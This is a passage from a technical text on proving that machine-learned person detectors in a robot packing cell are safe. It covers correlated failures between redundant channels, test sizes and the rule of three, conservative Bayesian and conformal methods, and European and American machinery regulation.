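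Engineers abbreviate voting rules as *N*oo*M*, for "*N* out of *M*", but do not agree on what the numbers count. Littlewood and Rushby use 1oo2 for a nuclear reactor that shuts down when either of two protection systems requests it. Gleirscher and colleagues call the same kind of rule 2oo2, because two channels have to agree before a train may continue. Other engineers use 2oo2 when both channels must request the stop. If two independent detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000, a buyer who wants either detector to stop the robot but gets a system that requires both will have about 2,000 times as many misses. It is therefore safer to ask whether the robot stops when only one detector reports a person.

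Software that combines image detectors has its own names for voting rules. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares affirmative voting, which accepts any detector's report, with unanimous voting, which requires all detectors to agree. Consensus voting requires at least half the detectors to agree, so with two detectors it is the same as affirmative voting.

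### The freight-train calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues used redundancy to argue that cameras alone could make a driverless freight train safe enough at up to 120 km/h. They limit missed obstacles to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the highest rate allowed for SIL 3.

Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The researchers assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They then make three calculations:

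1. If the channels are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles.
2. Obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, so one module fails to detect a danger 0.0016 × 2/24 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour.
3. With three independent modules, any of which can stop the train, the rate is 0.0016³ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour.

The study gives the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs. The error doesn't affect the result for three modules, which is nearly 300 times better than the limit.

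That result treats six camera channels as independent. To test whether the two channels in a module are independent, the researchers propose identifying the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, would then show whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the network.

This test does not show that the two channels fail independently, which the calculation requires. Two channels could use different parts of an image and still both miss an obstacle in low sunlight. Conversely, two good detectors should both use the pixels that show the obstacle, so their pixel sets would be related even if they never failed together. Failing to find a relationship is also weak evidence of independence, especially for rare misses. A direct test would compare which obstacles each channel missed.

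The proposed test also covers only the channels within a module. The researchers assume the modules are independent of each other because the modules would be trained differently and use different recognition software. They treat fog, snow and sandstorms separately, expecting at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. Partial loss of visibility is harder to handle because the images may look normal enough to pass that check while hiding a dark obstacle.

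Even slight dependence between the channels would overturn the result. To stay within 10⁻⁷ an hour, the train can have all six channels miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. Each channel misses one in 25, so the train exceeds the limit if more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses is shared by all six. If a tenth were shared, the train would miss an obstacle about every 3,000 hours, about a million times as often as calculated for independent channels.

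Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this use of redundancy only for random hardware faults, not for errors that come from imperfect machine learning. They instead propose approval under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

### Programs written separately can fail together

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to work separately, each writing a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

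The researchers then ran 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answers more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed together.

Many of the mistakes were natural ones that separate offices and computers would not have prevented. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be zero as well as 180 degrees.

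Knight and Leveson warned that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have since replicated the dependence between failures. Diversity often brought a significant gain, but usually less than independence would have given.

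Littlewood and Rushby explain the dependence by differences in difficulty. If one detector has missed someone, that person was probably hard to detect, so the other detector is more likely to miss them too. Take the earlier case in which a worker crouches in one entry out of 50 and a detector misses 5% of crouching workers but nobody else. It misses one entry in 1,000 overall. If a second detector has the same weakness, the probability that both miss is

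1/50 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 instead of one in a million. This is true even if the two detectors fail independently each time somebody crouches. Calculating with separate miss rates for each condition avoids part of the mistake, provided that the designer has thought of the condition.

### How often vision models make the same mistakes

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a simple formula for two networks with the same small miss rate *p*:

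*P*(both miss) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the networks' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The researchers trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66. With a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss one entry in 1,000 would both miss about one in 1,700, so the second detector would catch only 40% of the entries the first one missed.

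These networks made errors on roughly 9% to 34% of images, so the correlations may not carry over to an accurate person detector. Still, the errors were most correlated on images where the networks were most confident, and a confidence threshold cannot catch those errors. Networks that viewed a three-dimensional object from different directions had less correlated errors, but the correlation was still too high to justify multiplying their error rates.

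More recent measurements also found that detectors' errors overlap more than they would if they were independent. Nagao and Machida tested object detectors on 2,000 images from each camera in a driving simulator, counting both misses and false detections. One detector made errors on about 19% of objects. Five different detectors using the same camera all made errors on the same 4.4% of objects. If each had the first detector's error rate and their errors were independent, all five would make errors on only about 0.03% of objects.

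When a single detector used five cameras instead, it made errors in all five views on 9.7% of objects. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of using several cameras, because they were within 1.2 m of each other and the researchers counted only objects visible from the central one. Views from two cameras on opposite sides of the packing cell would differ much more, especially when the arm blocks one of them.

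The choice of detector mattered too. Two similar models from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, but FCOS and SSD, which have very different designs, shared errors on only 7%. Changing the design made almost no difference in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, but the only change was one extra layer in a small network. A supplier that runs two versions of the same model should therefore not present them as two independent detectors.

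Asking the same model twice is even less useful. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), vision-language models had to click on the right point. A second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors, while a different model repeated 29% to 48%. For GPT-6.1, a second call exposed 4 of 23 errors, and a different model exposed 14.

Some images are hard for every model. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every tested model misclassified, when chance would have produced at most about three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles. When at least five models failed a puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, such as overlooking a decisive detail. The researchers sorted the reasons into only 11 broad categories, so the models may not have made identical mistakes.

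None of these tests measured how often two detectors miss the same worker in a robot cell. A designer could measure it there, but proving a very low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, the packing cell would need about 27 million entries to show that the detectors were independent enough, compared with 30 million to prove the required miss rate. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments on ordinary software cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

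### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose making the second channel so simple that it may contain no design faults. They based the idea on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of software, and the designers claimed only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor.

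Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel has any design fault. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail through a design fault. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The simple channel's design is the same for every demand, so a failure of the complex channel on one demand does not change the probability that the design is faulty. Therefore

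*P*(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Here it is legitimate to multiply, because *p*_B does not measure how often the simple channel fails. But the assessors may not know the two values, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for common causes:

*P*(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

For a well-designed system, they suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The common cause accounts for half of this, so even if both channels improved tenfold, the total would fall only to about 10⁻⁵.

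When assessors can state how confident they are in each value, they can use a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo that multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. The rule does not assume that the assessors' beliefs about the two values are independent. If they are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

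In the packing cell, the scanner is the natural candidate for the simple channel, rather than a camera network, because a single miss in testing would disprove the network's perfection. Whether the scanner is perfect depends on the requirement. It might perfectly meet a requirement to stop the arm whenever something large enough enters its plane, but not a requirement to stop the arm for every person, because someone can reach over the plane.

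Littlewood and Rushby's example would also be too weak for this cell if taken literally. At ten entries an hour, a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per entry means an average of one failure every 5,000 hours, which is 200 times the rate PL d allows. The same probability would produce fewer failures in a reactor, where the protection system has to act far less often. But the calculation is pessimistic for the cell because it assumes that a common flaw would make every stop fail, and workers would discover such a flaw on the first day. A flaw that affects only someone standing on a pallet could stay hidden for years, and the scanner's PFH does not cover such design faults.

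### What a second sensor adds to the packing cell

Redundancy helps only with the parts that are duplicated. If the packing cell's scanner has a PFH of 10⁻⁷, adding 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the safety controller and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the arm gives a total of 2.85 × 10⁻⁷. Even a perfect camera could remove only the scanner's share, leaving 1.85 × 10⁻⁷.

If the scanner fails but the camera keeps stopping the arm, the failure may also go unnoticed until the camera misses someone. At one miss in 1,000 entries, that happens after 100 hours on average. The safety controller should compare the two sensors and report a fault if they repeatedly disagree, as the freight-train design does with its channels. The comparison must allow for people whom only the camera can detect, and it must never cancel a stop.

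The camera helps more by detecting people the scanner cannot see. Suppose one entry in 100 is a worker reaching over the scanner's plane. Without the camera, someone would be unprotected every ten hours. With a camera that misses one in 1,000 of these workers, this would happen every 10,000 hours. That rate is still 100 times the PL d limit, so the designer would also need a barrier that keeps people from reaching in, or a larger protective field.

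## Testing whether people are missed

The calculations so far have assumed a miss rate for the detector. A designer who wants credit for the detector has to measure that rate, and a lower target requires a longer test. The packing cell would need a very long test, because the PL d limit led to a target of one miss in ten million entries.

### How many entries a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a share *m* of entries, and each entry is independent of the others. The probability of *n* entries in a row without a miss is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

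(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector has no misses in *n* entries, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a detector with a higher rate would miss at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

A miss rate of 10⁻⁷ therefore takes 30 million entries without a miss. At ten entries an hour, one packing cell would need about 340 years. A fleet of 500 such cells running around the clock would need about eight months, provided that the cells have comparable workers, layouts and lighting, and that nobody changes the software during the test. Each miss makes the test longer:

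| Misses during the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Entries needed for 10⁻⁷ | Time for 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 million | 8 months |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 million | 13 months |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 million | 17 months |

The test plan has to set the number of entries and permitted misses in advance. Otherwise a team could keep testing until the figures happened to look good. If engineers retrain the network after a miss, they have a new detector and the count starts again.

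The detector also must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A detector that misses exactly one entry in ten million has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million entries without a miss. For a 90% chance, it can miss only about one in 285 million.

Workers need protection during those eight months, so the scanner must remain the active monitor while the camera system only records what it would have done. The scanner's log shows most of the camera system's misses, but not those where a worker reaches over the scanner's plane, so the test needs another record, such as video that people review. If that record omits half of the misses, the true limit is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

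### Why video frames are not separate trials

Thirty million images are much easier to collect than 30 million entries. At ten images a second, a worker who stays in view for 30 seconds appears in 300 images, so 30 million images of people come from only 100,000 entries. Results for images of the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so the test can only show that the miss rate is below three in 100,000, which is 300 times the target. Images of an empty cell can't test for misses, but they are useful for measuring false stops.

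A test should also record the longest run of missed images in each entry, because misses in a row can be more dangerous than scattered ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses an object after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. Fourteen misses scattered over a minute might do no harm, even though the share of missed images would be the same.

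The aircraft example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows how little a designer gains by testing images. Its network may miss the sign in 10% of images, because the software needs only six detections in 12 images. The number of test images *N* comes from a standard bound on sampling error:

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the permitted error in the measured miss rate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. With *ε* = 0.012 and *δ* = 0.001, testing the network takes 26,393 independent images. If images from the same approach to a sign are not independent, the test needs about 26,000 approaches. This is only a small saving over a direct test, which would take about 35,000 approaches without a miss at the same confidence. Only the direct test covers failures that persist across all 12 images.

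Even whole entries are not fully independent. If the same ten workers account for all the entries in a cell, a million entries provide little evidence about whether the monitor would miss an eleventh worker.

### The case against relying on tests alone

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned detectors existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

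Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If assessors know nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is

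*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a packing cell that has run for 1,000 hours without a miss has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The cell would need to have already run for a million hours without a miss to have an even chance of running for another million.

The packing cell's limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour is 10,000 times less strict than the flight computer's. Butler and Finelli class it as moderate reliability, and a large fleet could just about demonstrate it. The same fleet would need almost seven years to demonstrate PL e, and the manufacturer would surely have changed the software by then.

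*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) hold that the lowest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing is feasible. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand.

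### Adding prior evidence

Assessors usually know something before the test begins, such as how earlier versions performed. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that avoids this problem, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits them.

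Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the miss rate is no higher than a strict goal *ε*, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit *b*. In the most pessimistic case, the detector either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the limit. After *n* entries without a miss, the confidence that it meets the limit is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

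For the packing cell, take a limit of 10⁻⁷ and a goal ten times as strict:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Entries without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit | Time for 500 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 9 months |
| 75% | 21 million | 6 months |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 10 weeks |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who starts at 50% gains nothing over the rule of three, and one who starts at 95% need not test at all. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, which needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development process has succeeded *k* times out of *k*, an assessor who started from ignorance should put the probability that it succeeds again at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight similar detectors that had all met the goal of 10⁻⁸, and showing this by testing would take 300 million entries for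 each detector.

A single failure can undo the benefit. If the assessor's evidence cannot rule out a miss rate of practically zero, then on the most pessimistic interpretation, all the prior confidence rested on that possibility. One miss would refute that possibility, and no amount of further testing would restore the confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that the type of failure also matters. In one of its examples, a monitor makes a single error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log shows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, a cautious assessor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain confidence. Without that detail, the assessor would calculate that about a thousandth of that number is enough, which is too optimistic. The packing cell's log should therefore record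 misses and false stops separately.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor suspects that test results depend on one another, a clean record at first raises confidence in the system but may eventually lower it. A very long run without failure begins to suggest that the tests were all easy or that failures went unrecorded. In the packing cell, the test team can check for unrecorded failures by secretly disabling the camera system for some entries and confirming that the record shows each one as a miss.

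### Testing a smaller claim

Another reply is to rely on simple designs, as Littlewood and Rushby do for the second channel. This argument supports trusting the scanner and the safety controller, but not a neural network with millions of parameters.

Giving the network a smaller job helps more. In the earlier example, one entry in 100 is a worker reaching over the scanner's plane. If the camera has to protect only these workers, it can be allowed to miss one in 100,000 of them, and showing that it meets this limit takes 300,000 reaches without a miss. In normal work these reaches happen only once every ten hours, so one cell would need 340 years to collect enough. If people stage them at one every ten seconds, the test takes about five weeks of continuous running.

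Suppose the designer adds a barrier that prevents 99 out of 100 reaches. The camera can then be allowed to miss one in 1,000 of the remaining reaches, and testing this with 3,000 staged reaches takes little more than eight hours. Adding a barrier is the most practical way to credit a learned detector with reducing risk, although the designer also needs evidence that the barrier prevents 99% of reaches. The staged reaches must resemble those that get past the barrier, and many different people should perform them. Testing each layer on ordinary entries and multiplying the results, as in the freight-train study, would not show how the camera performs when the other layers fail.

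### A test procedure for the packing cell

The designer first writes down the conditions in which the detector has to work: who may enter, what they wear and carry, how bright the cell is by day and at night, and where goods may stand. A result applies only within these conditions. The test then covers the cases most likely to cause misses:

| What varies | Cases to include |
|---|---|
| Person | Tall and short, different builds and skin tones, people absent from the training data |
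| Posture | Walking, crouching, lying on the floor, leaning into a box |
| Clothing | Cardboard-coloured jacket, reflective vest, gloves, hood |
| Occlusion | Behind boxes, beside a pallet truck, behind the arm, only a forearm visible |
| Light | Normal, low sun, a failed lamp, strong reflections |

Choosing one of four cases from each of five rows gives 1,024 combinations. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for every combination would take about three million staged entries, so the team has to set priorities. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a way to rank tests of pedestrian detection. A condition gets more weight if a miss would have severe consequences, if the condition is common, if people are hard to detect in it, or if good average results might make engineers trust the detector too much.

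In a trial with 1,000 street images, 98.5% of the 200 top-ranked images contained a missed pedestrian and belonged to a risky condition, compared with 34% of 200 random ones. Much of this difference comes from how Hüger measured it. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risky condition, so random selection could not have averaged more than about 37%. Only two images were taken at night and only three had glare, too few to test either condition. Hüger recommends publishing a list of such gaps with the results, which is good advice for any detector.

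A test that concentrates on difficult cases doesn't give an overall miss rate. In Hüger's trial, the detector missed 87% of pedestrians in the images ranked hardest and 96% in the random ones. The rate may have been lower in the harder set because Hüger used the detector's own output to identify small or partly hidden pedestrians, so people it had missed completely could not raise an image's rank. In the packing cell, the team should choose cases from the scanner's log or by hand, not from what the camera network detected.

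The standard test bodies in IEC 61496 are simple objects, such as rods and cylinders, that stand in for a finger, an arm or a leg. They suit the scanner, which reacts to anything large enough. A network trained to recognise people should ignore a black cylinder, so the team needs to test the camera with real people, or with dummies it has compared with real people. IEC TS 62998, the sensor specification with minimum probabilities of a correct decision, fits the camera's task more closely.

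Some entries should happen during a fault. The team can freeze the video, delay it by 0.3 seconds, smear the lens, knock the camera out of alignment or overload its computer, each at a random moment while somebody walks in. The arm must still stop, or must already have stopped because the monitor detected the fault.

Each entry also needs a time limit. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a set of simulated traffic tests, counts a collision as avoided only if the system detects the pedestrian or cyclist early enough for the car to brake. In the packing cell, a light gate can record when the person crosses the edge of the field, and a separate sensor on the arm can record when it comes to rest. If the time between the two exceeds the 0.45 seconds assumed in the distance calculation, the entry counts as a miss, even if the network recognised the person. The team should also time the arm's slowest stop, as the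 distance calculation requires.

Finally, the test needs sites that contributed nothing to training or tuning. If a developer splits images at random, neighbouring frames of the same worker end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the detector look much better than it is. Developers should split the images by site and by person instead. The rule of three applies to sites as well. If a detector works at 20 new sites, up to 14% of all sites could still have a problem that makes it fail, such as an unusual floor or uniform. Developers also must not use the test sites to improve the network afterwards, because those sites would then no longer be new to it.

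### What simulated people can add

If a computer can process a simulated entry in a tenth of a second, it can process 30 million in about five weeks. Simulation can place people in thousands of positions around the arm, change the sun's position and reproduce near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage. It also makes it easy to check that a software change has not brought back an old fault.

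The resulting miss rate, however, applies to simulated people. If the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs in one entry in a million, and the detector always fails in that situation, the real miss rate is at least ten times the target, however many simulated entries the detector passes. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment, and about how it determines whether an answer is correct, then become more important.

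Evidence on how well simulation matches reality is limited. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared simulated detection failures with two real drives in which a person partly hid a stop sign. At 25 miles an hour, none of the models detected the sign, much as in some of the simulations. Two drives can show that a type of failure happens in reality, but not how often. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies in simulation and on a real arm in *ManiGuard* and found that the results partly agreed. They call simulation a useful but imperfect indication of real safety problems.

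Developers can also add people to real images. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), researchers inserted crossing pedestrians into driving images, and a current detector found 97.5% of them in one set and 99.7% in another. Either the detector or the editing could be responsible for a missed pedestrian, so these images are better for finding weaknesses than for measuring a very low miss rate.

### Conformal prediction

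Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the detector's threshold so that the chance of a miss stays below a set limit. It needs a calibration set, here a set of recorded entries that were not used in training. Each entry's score is the highest threshold at which the detector would still have stopped the arm in time.

Suppose the designer has 999 such entries and sets the threshold just low enough to catch all of them. The detector misses the next person only if that entry is harder than all 999. If the new entry comes from the same conditions, any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the hardest, so the probability of a miss is at most one in 1,000. More generally, if the threshold lets through the *k* hardest of *n* calibration entries,

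*P*(miss) ≤ (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

This holds for any network, however poor. A poor network simply gets a very low threshold and stops the arm all the time.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 999 entries, there is a 37% chance that the resulting threshold misses more than one entry in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold stays within that rate, the designer needs about 3,000 entries, as under the rule of three. The packing cell's target requires ten million calibration entries for the average guarantee and, again, 30 million for 95% confidence.

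It is also an average over people, so it can hide a high miss rate for crouching workers. Calibrating separately for them would fix this if there are enough recordings of them.

The method's main assumption is that future entries resemble those in the calibration set, so that their order carries no information. Winter jackets, a moved camera or a new shift can break this assumption without any warning from the software. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to set a threshold for known conditions, but it can't replace tests at new sites.

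### A proof of the decision logic

For one part of the monitor, a proof can replace testing. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a monitor's decision logic in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. The monitor, published in November, takes in the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, and any emergency signal. It assigns one of four risk levels, and each level has a fixed response:

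| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor lets the robot continue unhindered only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always chooses the mildest response its rules permit. Further violations can raise the risk level but never lower it. The proofs cover every possible combination of inputs, which no test could do. They apply to the program itself, so nobody has to show separately that it matches a mathematical model.

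The logic is simple, and most of these results follow almost directly from the table. The proof is still useful because mistakes in a few lines of code can disable a monitor. But it would not have revealed the August prototype's mishandled answers and timestamps, because those faults occurred before the information reached the decision logic.

The proofs also hold for any distance thresholds, including useless ones. If an engineer enters a stopping distance of 1.22 cm instead of 1.22 m, every theorem remains true. The proofs don't cover time either, because Rashid evaluated each situation separately, so there is no proof that the arm stops soon enough. The evaluation used seven made-up scenarios, without a robot or live sensors.

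Like the reachability shields, the monitor does not check the information it receives about whether people are present and how far away they are. In the first of Rashid's scenarios, nobody is present, so the robot continues. If the packing cell's camera were the monitor's only source of information about people and it missed a worker, the monitor would receive the same input as in that scenario and let the arm continue.

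## Getting approval and keeping the system safe in use

The packing cell's scanner comes with a certificate, but the certificate covers only the scanner, mounted and set up as its manual requires. If a fitter puts it 30 cm too close to the arm, the certificate remains valid and the cell is unsafe. Approving a cell therefore takes three assessments:

| Subject | Usual assessor | What a good result means for the packing cell | What it leaves open |
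|---|---|---|---|
| A component, such as the scanner | An outside body, hired by the maker | The scanner detects objects of a stated size, with a stated PFH | Whether the scanner is in the right place |
| A safety function, such as the protective stop | The integrator, sometimes with outside help | Scanner, controller and arm together reach PL d and stop within 0.45 s | Whether people can reach the arm another way |
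| The whole installation | The integrator | The cell meets the legal safety requirements | How people will use and change the cell |

In Europe, the last assessment ends with the CE marking, by which the manufacturer declares that the machine meets the applicable rules. The rules for machines will soon be those in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. A company that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Industrial robots are not among the machines that need a special procedure, so the manufacturer of an ordinary cell assesses it alone, and an outsider may never check the complete installation.

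### European rules for a learned person detector

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to July 2026. An early correction moved the start date from 14 January, and no later change has postponed it. Sellers may still supply products that reached the market under the old directive, and type-examination certificates issued under it stay valid until they expire.

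Makers of safety components that detect people, or of logic units that command a stop, may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work.

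A notified body must always assess products on a stricter list. This list includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such a system built in, although the notified body then has to assess only that system. The maker can have the body examine one specimen of a series, approve the company's quality system, or verify a single unit, which would suit a one-off packing cell.

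It is still unclear whether a network that stops learning before delivery is "self-evolving". The packing cell's detector is such a network, and Intertek (2025) notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters. On a plain reading, these systems aren't self-evolving because they can't change. But Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that the regulation's test is whether a system is capable of adapting, so even pre-trained models may fall under it if they behave adaptively in operation. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this broader reading.

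Manufacturers also found the wording unclear. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four industry associations asked the Commission to delay the two entries on self-evolving systems until at least 24 months after it had settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that a delay would itself create uncertainty and lead to more non-compliant machines. In March 2026 the associations dropped the request without giving a reason.

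The Commission's official guide might settle the question, but its part on AI is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 an expert group approved four chapters of the official guide, including one on cybersecurity. The draft on AI-supported safety functions did not yet have the full approval of the official guide's editors. Even when finished, the official guide will not be legally binding.

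The dispute probably matters less than it seems for a detector sold separately, because its maker would need a notified body on either reading. A detector with fixed parameters is still a device for detecting people, so its maker can avoid a notified body only by following suitable harmonised standards. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet.

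The wording matters more to an integrator who trains a detector for its own cells and never sells it separately. The list of person-detecting devices covers products on the market, so it may not cover a built-in detector. The integrator would then need a notified body only if the detector counts as self-evolving, and should check with one before building the cell.

### How the July 2026 amendment changed the AI rules

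A learned safety component would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

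EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, for example for a vision system that detects humans, but says the real effect depends on what the Commission writes.

From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, assessors will have to judge learned detectors mainly by general rules. Makers may also rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, where these exist. One general rule is that errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Read literally, this rule excludes any detector that ever misses a person. However, where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the machine to come as close to it as possible. None of this sets a permitted miss rate, so designers will probably keep using their own target, derived from PL d.

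The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component", which will affect what systems the new requirements cover. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't serve a safety function.

Under this test, an authority could treat the packing cell's camera system as a safety component if its maker advertises it as a way to prevent injuries, even though the designer takes no credit for it in the calculation. The learned policy might qualify too, because its failure could endanger people. The designer's best counterargument would be that the scanner and the safety controller protect people whatever the policy does.

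### Other standards and how far they have got

The United States has no CE marking for machinery, and its robot standard is voluntary. The Association for Advancing Automation's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 American National Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* describes R15.06 as the national adoption of both parts of ISO 10218. A cell designed to the international standard therefore largely meets the American one. According to ANSI, the new edition came out on 29 October 2025 and replaced the one from 2012.

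The American standard also has a third part, for companies that use robot cells. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that American and Canadian experts wrote this part because ISO standards do not address users. Owners elsewhere could adopt it voluntarily, since many of the problems described below begin after the integrator has left.

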